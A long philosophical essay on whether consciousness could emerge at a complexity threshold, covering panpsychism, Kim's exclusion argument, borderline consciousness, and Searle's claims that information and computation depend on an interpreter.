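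Both graded laws assume that consciousness comes in amounts. That fits the way people talk about being half asleep. But someone listening to an orchestra may not have more consciousness than someone listening to a flute, and perhaps just has a more complicated experience.

### Strawson's case for panpsychism

Strawson thinks no law could produce experience from matter that has none. His argument goes roughly like this:

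1. Experience is real and physical.
2. Whatever emerges does so because of something about the things it emerges from.
3. Nothing about wholly non-experiential matter could account for experience.
4. So the matter in brains is not wholly non-experiential.

Liquidity satisfies premise 2, because the forces between molecules account for it. Strawson argues that if things could emerge with nothing to account for them, anything could emerge from anything. He therefore prefers panpsychism, the view that experience is present in the basic ingredients of matter.

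Defenders of strong emergence can answer that explanation has to stop somewhere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, physicists have added basic laws before, for electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force, when the older laws could not explain the evidence. And a basic law wouldn't allow just anything to emerge from anything else, since it would specify exactly what emerges from what.

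This answers the worry about chaos, but a psychophysical law would still be unusual. The law of gravitation relates masses and distances to forces, all of which belong to structure and dynamics, while a psychophysical law would relate structure to something outside both. It might also apply only to enormous arrangements. Smart objected in 1959 that he could not believe in ultimate laws relating simple things to configurations of perhaps billions of neurons, and a threshold law is a clear example of such a law.

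The philosophers Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong suggest instead that particles may always have had a disposition to produce experience together, which takes effect only in the right arrangement. Someone who watched the early universe would have seen no sign of it. This satisfies premise 2, but Strawson could fairly reply that such a disposition is the unexplained law under another name.

Panpsychists also need a rule about complex systems. In *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, Schwitzgebel (2023) asks whether, if an electron is conscious, so is every pair of electrons and every scattered collection of particles in the universe. If so, each particle in your body belongs to something like 10 to the power 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. Most panpsychists will want to say that brains form a single subject and random collections do not. They then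 need a law that determines which combinations form a subject, and that law may well include a threshold.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if mental properties are distinct from physical ones, they have no causal work left to do. Applied to a pain that makes someone pull their hand off a stove, the argument is:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
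2. The pain depends on a brain state that occurs at the same time.
3. The pain is not identical to that brain state or to any other physical state.
4. Physical effects do not generally have two separate sufficient causes.
5. So the pain does not cause the hand to move.

By premise 1, the movement has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state. If the pain were also a sufficient cause, the movement would have two sufficient causes, like a window that two stones hit at once. That can happen now and then, but it would be strange if it happened whenever anyone acted on a feeling.

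The argument also applies to mental effects. Suppose the pain seems to cause a fear of stoves. The fear depends on a later brain state, which the earlier brain state produces. The earlier brain state thereby produces the fear, and the pain again has no causal role.

Kim rejected premise 3 and identified mental properties with physical ones. Weak emergentists usually say instead that the two causes do not compete, because the causal powers of a mental state are among those of the brain state that realizes it. Strong emergentists cannot easily use this reply, because they hold that the pain is something additional that only a law of nature connects to the brain.

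They can also reject premise 1 and give consciousness new powers, or accept the conclusion and become epiphenomenalists, who hold that the brain produces experience but experience has no effects. Epiphenomenalism is consistent, but it implies that people's pains play no part in making them say they are in pain. Panpsychists such as Strawson do better here because they count experience as part of the physical cause.

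Epiphenomenalism also makes a threshold law hard to test. If *c*₀ is 100, systems at 99 and 101 would behave and report almost identically, and they would do the same if *c*₀ were 200. However closely researchers matched reports with complexity, they would have to assume that the reports accurately describe experiences that did not cause them. *Emergence* notes a similar difficulty in the dispute between epiphenomenalism and the physicalist view that the gap lies in human concepts. The laws of physics are the same on both views, so it is hard to see how scientific progress could decide between them.

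### The conflict with tested physics

In *What is emergence?*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2020) argues that strong emergence is incompatible with the known laws of nature because it would require objects whose behaviour conflicts with the standard model, the best-tested theory of particles. The model covers anything made of particles, including brains, even though nobody can use it to calculate what a brain will do. She makes the same point about high-temperature superconductors. Nobody can calculate their behaviour from the model either, but nobody has shown that they violate it.

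Carroll similarly argues that physicists know the particles and forces in everyday matter well enough to rule out a new influence on the brain. A defender of new powers can reply, as the philosopher Brian McLaughlin points out, that the general equations of quantum mechanics allow for any force, so an extra force in complex systems would not contradict them. McLaughlin adds that there is no evidence for such forces. He seems to be right about both, but the lack of evidence matters more, because someone would have to detect neurons departing from known physics when a brain becomes conscious to show that such a force exists.

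But this objection concerns emergent powers. Hossenfelder defines strong emergence as novel behaviour that nobody could derive from the parts, and says anything consistent with the standard model would not really be strong emergence. Chalmers's definition covers all truths about a phenomenon, including how it feels. A quality that left every particle on its predicted path would be strongly emergent on his definition, and no experiment in physics could count against it. Her conclusion that consciousness is, as far as anyone knows, weakly emergent therefore also assumes that an account of everything brains do would include everything about what people feel.

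Given physics and the exclusion argument, strong emergentists must either say that consciousness has effects, and predict anomalies that nobody has seen, or deny that it has effects, and explain why people's talk about it should be trustworthy. Most people who think consciousness is strongly emergent because of how it feels will find it easier to deny that it has effects.

### When does an embryo become conscious?

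A threshold law also has to cope with the fact that complexity builds up gradually. Consider how a child develops:

1. A fertilized egg is not conscious, and a one-year-old child is.
2. Development leads from one to the other through very small physical changes.
3. At every moment, consciousness is either definitely present or definitely absent.
4. So at some point a very small change brings consciousness into being.

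The human cortex gains about 16 billion neurons, nearly all before birth, which averages roughly 700 a second over nine months. If premise 3 is true, a fetus begins to feel something in one particular second, when it has gained a few hundred more neurons or a few more connections. Evolution raises the same problem, since one species of toad might have just enough complexity to be conscious while its nearest relative, almost identical, has slightly too little.

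Premise 3 is that consciousness has no borderline cases. Baldness has them, since some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Borderline consciousness seems impossible to many people, because a faint experience is still an experience, just as a dim light is still on.

Antony (2008), in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, turns this intuition into an argument. He says that to have a vague concept, people must be able to conceive of a series of cases that runs gradually from things that clearly fall outside it to things that clearly fall under it. For baldness, they can imagine men with fewer and fewer hairs. He finds nothing that could vary in a comparable way for consciousness. A point of view will not do, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Neurons will not do either, because the concept of consciousness leaves open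 whether neurons have anything to do with it. Antony concludes that the concept of a conscious state is sharp.

The philosopher Michael Tye finds a paradox here, because the physical candidates for consciousness all have borderline cases. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of his 2021 book, explains that candidates such as brain-wide activity come in degrees, so any exact cut-off would be arbitrary. Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness* applies his argument to brain rhythms. Francis Crick and Christof Koch connected consciousness with neurons that fire in rhythm at around 40 cycles per second. "Around 40" is vague, and it could be made precise as 39 to 41, 38.9 to 41.1, or any of endlessly many other ranges with an equal claim. Firing within each range is a different property, so these properties cannot all be consciousness,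 and because nothing favours one over the rest, none of them is.

If consciousness is sharp, then, it is not physical, and it must have entered the world through a brute law. Tye finds that hard to believe too, so he splits consciousness into a sharp element, which all matter has always had, and an arrangement of matter that makes an animal conscious and that appeared gradually. An animal can be a borderline case of the arrangement but not of the element. This view gives up premise 3 for animals and embryos. It also places the sharp element at the beginning of the universe, so the element does not depend on complexity.

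Tye's argument about rhythms shows that no exact range could be identical to consciousness. A defender of strong emergence can accept this but argue that a basic law could single out one range as the one that produces consciousness, much as the law of gravitation contains one specific value for the strength of gravity. The choice of range would be arbitrary, but the values of basic constants may be arbitrary too.

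### Schwitzgebel's defence of borderline cases

Schwitzgebel rejects premise 3. He argues there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line, or there are borderline cases. He thinks anyone with a broadly scientific view of consciousness should reject the first three.

A sharp line could mark a large change or a tiny one. If a fetus went from nothing to rich experience in an instant, as the step law says, we would expect much else to change at the same time, just as water suddenly becomes hard and able to bear weight when it freezes. But nobody has found a moment in fetal development when behaviour and brain activity are transformed together, and even birth takes time. Falling asleep is not an example either, because people dream. Schwitzgebel argues that if consciousness switched on while almost nothing else changed, it would be cut off from its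 basis in the brain and from all the evidence for it, and would hardly affect what anyone does.

That reply is weak against an epiphenomenalist, who already accepts that consciousness has no effects. Schwitzgebel is addressing people who think consciousness consists in something the brain does. If consciousness instead depends on a separate psychophysical law, a silent switch is possible, though nobody could ever find out when it happened.

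The tiny change corresponds to the ramp law. Schwitzgebel compares it to owning a single penny, which is definitely different from owning nothing but hardly affects what one can buy. One can imagine a visual field that shrinks to a grey dot, which then goes out. It is hard to find an animal that has only the dot. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably sees more than a dot. The same goes for ants and snails. The search for the smallest experience leads to systems as simple as a thermostat, where Chalmers once suggested it might be, and the position is then close to panpsychism.

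This leaves borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is something it is like to be the system. Most scientific theories of consciousness would allow for them. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to processes such as memory, speech and planning, and availability comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel points out in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that an AI system, too, could make information available to only some of its processes.

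He replies to Antony that the demand to imagine a borderline case is unfair. People want to know what it would be like to be a fetus in that state, but a borderline state is not definitely like anything, so whatever they imagine will be wrong. Someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald men would never see a borderline case, but could not conclude that there were none. He adds that people can use a concept successfully while misunderstanding its limits, as people in 1500 could talk about living things without knowing how life shades into chemistry.

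This seems to me a good answer to the argument from imagination, though it does not by itself show that borderline cases exist. To show that, Schwitzgebel relies on the graded basis of consciousness, but a psychophysical law would supply the link between that basis and consciousness. The law could be sharper than the processes it applies to if its quantity *C* had an exact value for each system.

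A brain may not have an exact complexity value, however, because there is no precise fact about which molecules at its edge belong to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument from the philosophers Dean Zimmerman and William Hasker. Basic laws probably do not involve vague conditions, so if consciousness depends on a basic law, whatever is conscious may have to be something without vague boundaries, such as a non-physical mind. One could avoid this by writing the law for exact regions of space, but then many overlapping regions in one head would meet the threshold, and the law would have to specify which of them are conscious.

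Alternatively, the law itself could be vague. It would need a borderline zone with blurred edges, because if exact lower and upper limits replaced *c*₀, one more neuron could still move a fetus from definitely unconscious to borderline. No known basic law is vague in this way. Under weak emergence, consciousness follows from what neurons do, as baldness follows from the hairs on a head, so it can have borderline cases without a law that defines them.

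### Doubts that consciousness emerges from matter

All of these laws assume that consciousness first appeared late in the history of the universe. Schleisman and Levin regard this assumption as a habit of materialist thinking that researchers rarely notice. They want dualism and idealism back in the discussion, though they do not try to refute materialism. Idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental, so they need no law by which matter produces experience. They still have to explain why a blow to the head or a dose of propofol affects consciousness so much.

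Their evidence against materialism is weak. They say that experiments in quantum mechanics reveal a dependence on subjective perspective, but on some interpretations a measurement is a physical interaction that needs no conscious observer. They also suggest, with Helen Keller in mind, that consciousness may be a kind of force that uses whatever mechanisms it finds, biological or otherwise. Such a force faces the same objection from physics as other emergent powers if it moves anything, and it is hard to see in what sense it uses mechanisms if it doesn't.

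They also make a more modest proposal, that consciousness may be graded, because evolution and development are continuous and even cells and tissues solve problems. But continuity does not show that consciousness comes in degrees. Hair also thins continuously, which makes some men borderline bald. Continuity in the brain could similarly give an embryo a borderline stage without giving adults different amounts of consciousness.

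Their doubt about the starting point is harder to dismiss. Under a threshold law, nothing below *c*₀ feels anything. The evidence for this comes from people who wake up and report no experience, and nobody can collect such reports from an embryo, a jellyfish or a single cell.

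## Whether information needs an interpreter

Searle objects that information presupposes a conscious interpreter. If it does, a threshold law that made consciousness depend on information would be circular. Whether he is right depends on what "information" means, since people use the word for the quantity Shannon defined, for reliable correlations such as the one between a tree's rings and its age, and for the meaning of a sentence.

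### Shannon's quantity

Shannon studied how to send messages accurately over a telecommunication channel. As Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) recall in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, he explicitly set aside what the messages might mean. A telegram telling a broker to buy carries as many bits as one telling the broker to sell, if the two are equally likely.

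Shannon's measure, entropy, requires a list of possible messages and a probability for each. A throw of a fair die yields log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits if the list contains the six faces. If the list contains only winning and losing, the throw yields 1 bit for a gambler who has bet on an even number and 0.65 bits for one who has bet on a six. The die itself does not determine which list is correct.

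The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses a traffic light as an example in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*. In Rome, a light can be red, amber or green. In Oxford, red and amber also light up together just before green, so the list of states needs a fourth entry. An engineer building the light needs wavelengths instead. Floridi calls the choice of list a decision about how to regard the phenomenon. But the decision is not entirely free, because the Roman list has no entry for Oxford's combined red and amber.

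Anyone who calculates an entropy has to choose a list of alternatives, but the alternatives may exist without that choice. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 settings and opens at one of them. However someone describes the lock, the setting affects whether it opens and the colour of the dials doesn't. Probabilities can also be independent of opinion, since a loaded die lands on six too often even if everyone thinks it is fair. Shannon's quantity is therefore relative to a set of alternatives, much as complexity is relative to a vocabulary, but it doesn't depend on a conscious being to interpret the messages.

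### Natural information

Natural information is a reliable correlation between two things. Many trees add about one ring a year, so the number of rings depends on the tree's age. One can measure the strength of such a correlation by mutual information, the quantity behind neural complexity. In terms of probabilities, it is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

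The sum runs over every pair of states. The fraction compares how often two states occur together with how often they would by chance.

Take a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch. Suppose the room is cold half the time, and the switch is in the wrong position one time in ten, whether the room is cold or warm:

| | Switch closed | Switch open |
|---|---|---|
| Room cold | 0.45 | 0.05 |
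| Room warm | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the switch moved at random, each combination would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), which is 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits. A switch that was never wrong would give 1 bit, and a random one would give none. The result is the same whether or not anyone looks at the thermostat.

This number measures how much information the switch carries about the room, but not what information it carries. In his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) remarks that nobody can average the news that his grandmother had a stroke with the news that his daughter is getting married. He therefore defines the content of a single signal. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if two conditions hold:

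1. Given *r* and *k*, the probability that *s* is *F* is 1.
2. Given *k* alone, that probability is less than 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. When the faulty thermostat's switch is closed, the probability that the room is cold is only 0.9, so on Dretske's definition the switch does not carry the information that the room is cold, despite the 0.53 bits.

Dretske requires a probability of 1 for several reasons, one of which is that information should survive copying. If each of two links in a chain were 91% reliable, the whole chain might be only 83% reliable. With a threshold of 90%, the information would be lost even though each link had passed it on. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks that requiring a probability of 1 is a mistake, but not one that ruins Dretske's general plan.

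Real instruments also seem unable to achieve a probability of 1, since springs weaken and wires corrode. Dretske answers that when we talk about information, we always treat some background conditions as fixed, such as the spring's stiffness, and assess the signal under those conditions. He admits that there is something "arbitrary or pragmatic" about which conditions we fix.

An observer might therefore enter Dretske's account in two places, through *k* and through the background conditions. Dretske addresses *k* with a chess example. Suppose you know that your opponent's knight could have moved to only two squares, because your opponent's own pieces block the rest. If you learn that it did not move to one, you also learn that it moved to the other. Someone without that background knowledge learns only that the knight is not on the first square. Some information would therefore remain even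 if no receiver knew anything beforehand.

The choice of background conditions is harder to remove, but once the conditions are set, whether the reading depends on the temperature is a fact about the instrument. One can also avoid this difficulty by using mutual information and counting weak springs as a source of error, which slightly lowers the result. Someone still has to choose which instruments to count and over what period, just as someone has to choose a list of messages.

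Dretske also requires information to rest on more than coincidence. His thermometer carries information about his own room and not about yours, even if both are at 72 °F, because it would not read 72 unless his room were at that temperature. He treats information as something that "was in this world before we got here" so that it can help explain minds. If we start with beings who can already interpret things, he argues, we assume what we set out to explain.

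### Meaning and Searle's thesis

Natural information cannot be false. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Meaning doesn't depend on truth in this way, because the sentence "this tree is 80 years old" means the same thing whether the tree is 80 or 70. A statement can also carry information that isn't part of its meaning. For example, when Herman says he won't come to a party, his words may carry the information that he speaks English.

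Searle's thesis covers information in general. In October 2014 he reviewed one of Floridi's books. Floridi replied in The New York Review of Books, and Searle answered that "all information is dependent on conscious minds". He held, as in his exchange with Koch and Tononi, that the only observer-independent information is in conscious thought. In his view, books and temperature gauges carry information only in relation to the people who use them.

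But in *Consciousness and Language*, a review of Searle's 2002 book of the same name, Joëlle Proust quotes him as conceding that tree rings contain information about age in "a perfectly reasonable, but a different meaning" of the term. Information in that sense is just an exact covariance between the rings and the years. Proust argues that Searle's own notion of information is epistemic, so that information is present only if a thinker can read it off. Its dependence on minds then follows from his definition, and cannot count against people who use the word in Dretske's sense.

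### Four test cases

Tree rings are the easiest case. Trees were adding them long before anyone existed to count them, so the correlation between rings and age needs no interpreter, as Searle agrees. But the tree does not use the number of its rings for anything, and the rings cannot be mistaken. If a tree fails to add a ring in a bad year, a person who counts the rings may get its age wrong, but the error is in the person's belief.

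A thermostat uses its correlation with the temperature to control the heater, whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle has a stronger case that error depends on an observer. If the heater comes on at 25 °C, the thermostat is faulty in a family home but may be working perfectly in a greenhouse, because the standard comes from the people who made or bought it.

A cell builds proteins by joining amino acids in an order that depends on its genes. In the genetic code, each group of three letters, called a codon, either adds a particular amino acid or ends the chain. The codon UGA usually ends it, but in human mitochondria, which supply cells with energy and have a few genes of their own, UGA adds the amino acid tryptophan. What a codon does depends on the molecules around it, much as the effect of a word depends on who hears it. Nobody designed the genetic code or chose it for a purpose, and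 on most views cells were using it for billions of years before anything was conscious.

Searle can reply that all of this is chemistry, and that biologists supply the word "code". That would be a good reply if the code were only a correlation, but biologists also say that a cell can make an error, such as adding the wrong amino acid. This seems to be true regardless of what anyone wants from the cell. If so, the genetic code has one feature of meaning, a standard of correctness, that the thermostat gets only from its owners. The main issue for theories of meaning based on biology is whether such a standard can exist without a mind to set it.

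A book in a dead language is the example that best fits Searle's thesis that information needs an interpreter. Dretske holds that information is on the printed page whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. He is clearly right about natural information, since the ink and handwriting of an old manuscript can show where it came from. A text also seems to keep its meaning when nobody can read it. For about 3,000 years nobody could read the Linear B tablets from Crete and mainland Greece, until Michael Ventris showed in 1952 that their language was an early form of Greek. He could have been wrong, as earlier decipherers had been, so he was discovering a meaning rather than assigning one. But the tablets had that meaning because people once used the signs in a certain way, and the same marks would mean nothing if erosion had scratched them into a cliff. Searle's thesis can therefore account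 for the tablets if it allows the interpreters to be dead.

### Meaning as a product of natural selection

The philosopher Ruth Millikan tries to explain how a signal could be true or false without anyone having decided what it means. Her theory is a form of teleosemantics, which derives a signal's meaning from biological functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why simpler theories fail. If a mental state meant whatever causes it, then a thought of a cat caused by paper blowing down the street would mean "cat or paper", and you would not have made a mistake.

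Millikan looks instead at the consumer of a signal, the system that responds to it. To find out what a signal means, one asks three questions:

1. Which system responds to the signal?
2. What did earlier systems of that type do that helped them to survive and spread?
3. What had to be true of the world, when the signal occurred, for this to work?

*Teleosemantics* holds that a signal means the condition under which responding to it helped the responders' ancestors. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. Similarly, vervet monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up at another and look down at a third. These calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because those are the predators the responses protect against.

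Millikan's theory does not seem to require a consumer to be conscious, as beavers and monkeys probably are. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Dretske discusses how someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacteria upwards to their death. On Millikan's theory, the consumer is whatever makes the bacterium swim in the direction of the pull. Swimming that way helped earlier bacteria only when it led to water with little oxygen, so the pull means that such water lies in that direction. Near the bar magnet this is false, so the bacterium has made a mistake by a standard that no conscious being set.

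According to PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content*, the main objection to such theories is that they cannot assign determinate functions, and so cannot assign determinate meanings. One could equally say that the function of the bacterium's magnets is to detect magnetic north, in which case the bar magnet did not mislead the bacteria. Similarly, a frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and its visual state might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", since its ancestors benefited from all of these together.

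Millikan chooses food, because a frog's ancestors gained nothing from snapping at other small dark things. But this rule can give odd results. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they look at something red. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag in their midst. Millikan accepts this result. It is a serious problem for a theory of what creatures think, but less serious for one that only has to explain how signals can be wrong.

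Searle makes a different objection in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), arguing that functions are observer-relative too. Hearts both pump blood and make noise, and in his view we call pumping their function only because we value survival. Defenders of teleosemantics answer that by "function" they mean a fact about history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they made noise, and that is true whether or not anyone values survival. This answer seems right, although the standard it gives is weaker than what people usually mean by "ought", because it implies only that a stopped heart has failed to do what earlier hearts did to spread, not that this is bad.

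The reliance on history also causes a problem. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses Swampman, a being that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp and is physically just like a normal person. It would talk and act like one, but nothing in it has a history of selection. On Millikan's theory, its thoughts would therefore have no meaning, at least at first, which many people find unbelievable. If Swampman would still be conscious, consciousness does not depend on this kind of meaning.

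The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin doubt that teleosemantics explains meaning at all, and say it accounts only for a poorer relation between an organism and the world. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, point out that this objection relies on two separate demands. The first is that contents be true or false. The second is that they be as fine-grained as thoughts, so that one can think of the morning star without thinking of the evening star, although both are Venus. The bacterium seems to meet the first demand but not the second. That would make it a poor model of human thought, but it would still be an example of a signal that can be wrong without anyone interpreting it.

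### Meaning as information that helps a system persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. They intend the definition to apply to any physical system, including one that did not evolve, and to depend only on how the system and its environment now affect each other, not on their history.

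To calculate semantic information, one chooses a period of time and a viability function, which measures how well the system is maintaining itself at the end of that period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use low entropy as the measure, because only a tiny share of the ways of arranging an organism's atoms would leave it alive. One then scrambles the correlations between the system and its environment, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether viability falls. Semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that one can keep without changing viability.

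In their main example, food lies in one of five places in a row, all equally likely. An agent starts in the middle, at place 3, and knows exactly where the food is. It moves towards the food and eats it once it is within one place of it. If it goes too long without eating, it dies. The agent begins with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. But if the food is at place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it at once, so it loses nothing if it cannot tell these places apart. It only has to distinguish three cases, "place 1", "places 2 to 4" and "place 5", with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. That takes

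2 × 1/5 × log₂ 5 + 3/5 × log₂(5/3) = 1.37 bits

So 1.37 of the agent's 2.32 bits are semantic, and the other 0.95 make no difference to its survival.

The definition gives sensible results in other cases too. A rock moved to another field would last about as long as before, so it has almost no semantic information. A bird that has hidden food for the winter would be more likely to die in an unfamiliar forest, so its memory of the hiding places counts as semantic information. Swampman would have semantic information from the start if what he seemed to remember about the world helped him stay alive.

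The usual objection is that the viability function still depends on an observer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that it is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". They reply that a system must continue to exist to achieve almost any other goal, and that one might eventually derive the function from the system's own dynamics. *The Physics of Life* (2025) goes further and treats viability as emerging from those dynamics rather than imposed from outside.

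Applications of the theory suggest that researchers still choose how to measure viability. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) uses a simulated forager's expected lifetime, which is a natural choice, but notes that "system existence" has several possible definitions. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) allows viability to be the free energy an agent extracts, the work it expends, or a resource such as carbon. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses the capacity of a molecular communication channel, which has little to do with staying alive. Low entropy isn't a neutral measure either. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so by this measure a person who turned into a rhinoceros would have survived.

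This objection shows that the amount of semantic information depends on a choice, but not that the underlying facts do. The bird would starve without its memory, whichever function a scientist picks. A more serious problem is that the definition leaves out much of what people call meaning. Knowing the date of a medieval battle rarely helps anyone survive, but the date is not meaningless to the person who knows it. The definition also has no clear place for error, because it identifies the content of a state with a set of probabilities for the environment. If, given the agent's state, the food is 90% likely to be on the left but is actually on the right, something unlikely has happened, but the state was not false. Kolchinsky and Wolpert have defined information that is useful to a system, which is more than correlation but less than meaning.

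### A user and a conscious user

In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi compares semantic information to food. Whether something is food depends on the organism as well as on the substance, so food is not simply out there like a mountain. Nor is it a matter of opinion, since sand is never food for us. A train timetable, he says, likewise depends on both the message and the receiver. Searle's reply did not take up the comparison, which exposes a gap in the argument from interpreters:

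1. Meaning requires an interpreter.
2. An interpreter is conscious.
3. So meaning requires consciousness.

If an interpreter is anything that uses a signal to guide what it does, the first premise is plausible, and all the biological theories accept something like it. But the second premise is then false unless bacteria are conscious, because they use signals in this way too.

If an interpreter is instead someone who understands the signal, the second premise is more plausible, but Millikan denies the first. Searle could say that only understanding gives signals real meaning, and that bacteria merely behave as if their magnets meant something. He may be right about the kind of meaning that books have. A defender of the threshold claim can accept this and still say that brains process information in a more modest sense, by using correlations with the world to guide behavior. To show that this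 too presupposes consciousness, Searle would need to argue that only conscious things can use signals.

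## Whether a physical system computes only under an interpretation

Defenders of the threshold claim could appeal to computation instead of information. Computing might seem to need no interpreter, since a pocket calculator goes through its steps whether or not anyone reads the display. Searle, however, holds that nothing in the physics of a calculator or a brain makes it a computer, and that each computes only relative to someone who describes it that way. If he is right, computational functionalism implies that a person's consciousness depends on how somebody describes that person's brain.

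### What it takes to implement a computation

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out. Philosophers often study it with finite-state automata, which have a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) borrows Turing's example of a three-position wheel that advances one position every second unless a brake holds it. A lamp is on when the wheel is in its last position.

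| State | Next state, brake off | Next state, brake on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | q1 | off |
| q2 | q3 | q2 | off |
| q3 | q1 | q3 | on |

To say that a real wheel implements this table, we need a mapping *f* from the wheel's physical states to the table's states. On the simplest definition, the wheel implements the table if, whenever a physical state *x* causes another state *y*, the table leads from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*y*). Carroll and Parola impose much the same condition on emergent theories.

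Things made of quite different materials could meet this condition, as functionalists expect. The dispute is about how freely one may choose the mapping.

### The Chinese Room and the later argument about syntax

Searle's best-known argument against computational theories of mind, the Chinese Room of 1980, raises no doubts about mappings. In his 1990 retelling in Scientific American, Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book for handling them. People outside pass in some symbols, and he looks up their shapes and passes others back. The rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the symbols. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

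A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, gives a version in which the man's brain and the marks on the paper have different causal organizations, so the room may contain two minds, much as one computer can run two programs. Another reply puts the program in a robot with a camera and limbs. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, endorse Searle's answer that the camera only supplies more symbols. Neither the man's ignorance nor the appeal to a larger system shows whether the whole system understands anything.

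The Chinese Room argument assumes that the man in the room is running a program. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle questioned that as well. He separated the question in his title from the question of whether the mind is a program, which he thought the Chinese Room had answered. He summed up the difference in a letter to The New York Review of Books. The Chinese Room showed that "semantics is not intrinsic to syntax", meaning that rules for handling symbols do not give the symbols a meaning. His new claim was that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", meaning that physics alone does not even make something a symbol.

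Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument*, a set of course notes, puts the later argument into numbered premises. In slightly simpler words, it goes like this:

1. The same computation can run in many different materials.
2. If so, one can describe anything at all as running it.
3. If one can describe anything at all as running a computation, then running one is not a physical property.
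4. So running a computation is not a physical property.

Searle thinks that a wall, for example, is running the early word processor WordStar under the right description, because some pattern of movement among its molecules matches the program's steps.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. People make keys from brass, steel and plastic, but that doesn't make a sponge a key under some description. MIT Open Learning Library's course notes quote Searle's remark that 0s and 1s, as symbols, "have no essential physical properties". This may be true, but keys also share no single metal or shape, and whether a particular piece of brass opens a particular lock still doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Premise 2 therefore needs separate support. A simple electronic circuit supports a much weaker version of it, and a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam supports something close to the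 full version.

### A gate that computes both AND and OR

A logic gate is a small circuit that combines two inputs into one output. Bishop and Nasuto describe a gate whose output is 5 volts only when both of its inputs are 5 volts. They credit the point it illustrates to Spencer, Roesch and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Platforms of Computation*. In this table, T stands for true and F for false:

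| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means true | If 0 V means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | T, T → T | F, F → F |

Some logic gates output 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means true, such a gate computes AND. If 0 volts means true, the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR. Nothing in the circuit determines which reading is correct. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what a physical system computes always depends in part on how an observer maps its physical states to computational ones.

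The example shows less than Searle needs, because the gate can compute only some functions, however its voltages are labelled. There are 16 functions that assign true or false to each of the four combinations of two inputs. Even if each of the gate's three wires can be labelled separately, so that 5 volts means true on one and false on another, there are only eight labellings, which yield eight of the 16 functions. No labelling yields the other eight, which include "exactly one input is true" and every function that ignores an input.

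The two readings in the table may not conflict. Suppose the gate controls a vault, each input is at 5 volts when its key is turned, and the vault opens when the output is at 5 volts. One engineer says that the vault opens if both keys are turned. Another says that it stays shut if either key is not turned. The first has described the gate as AND and the second as OR, but both have stated the same fact about the vault.

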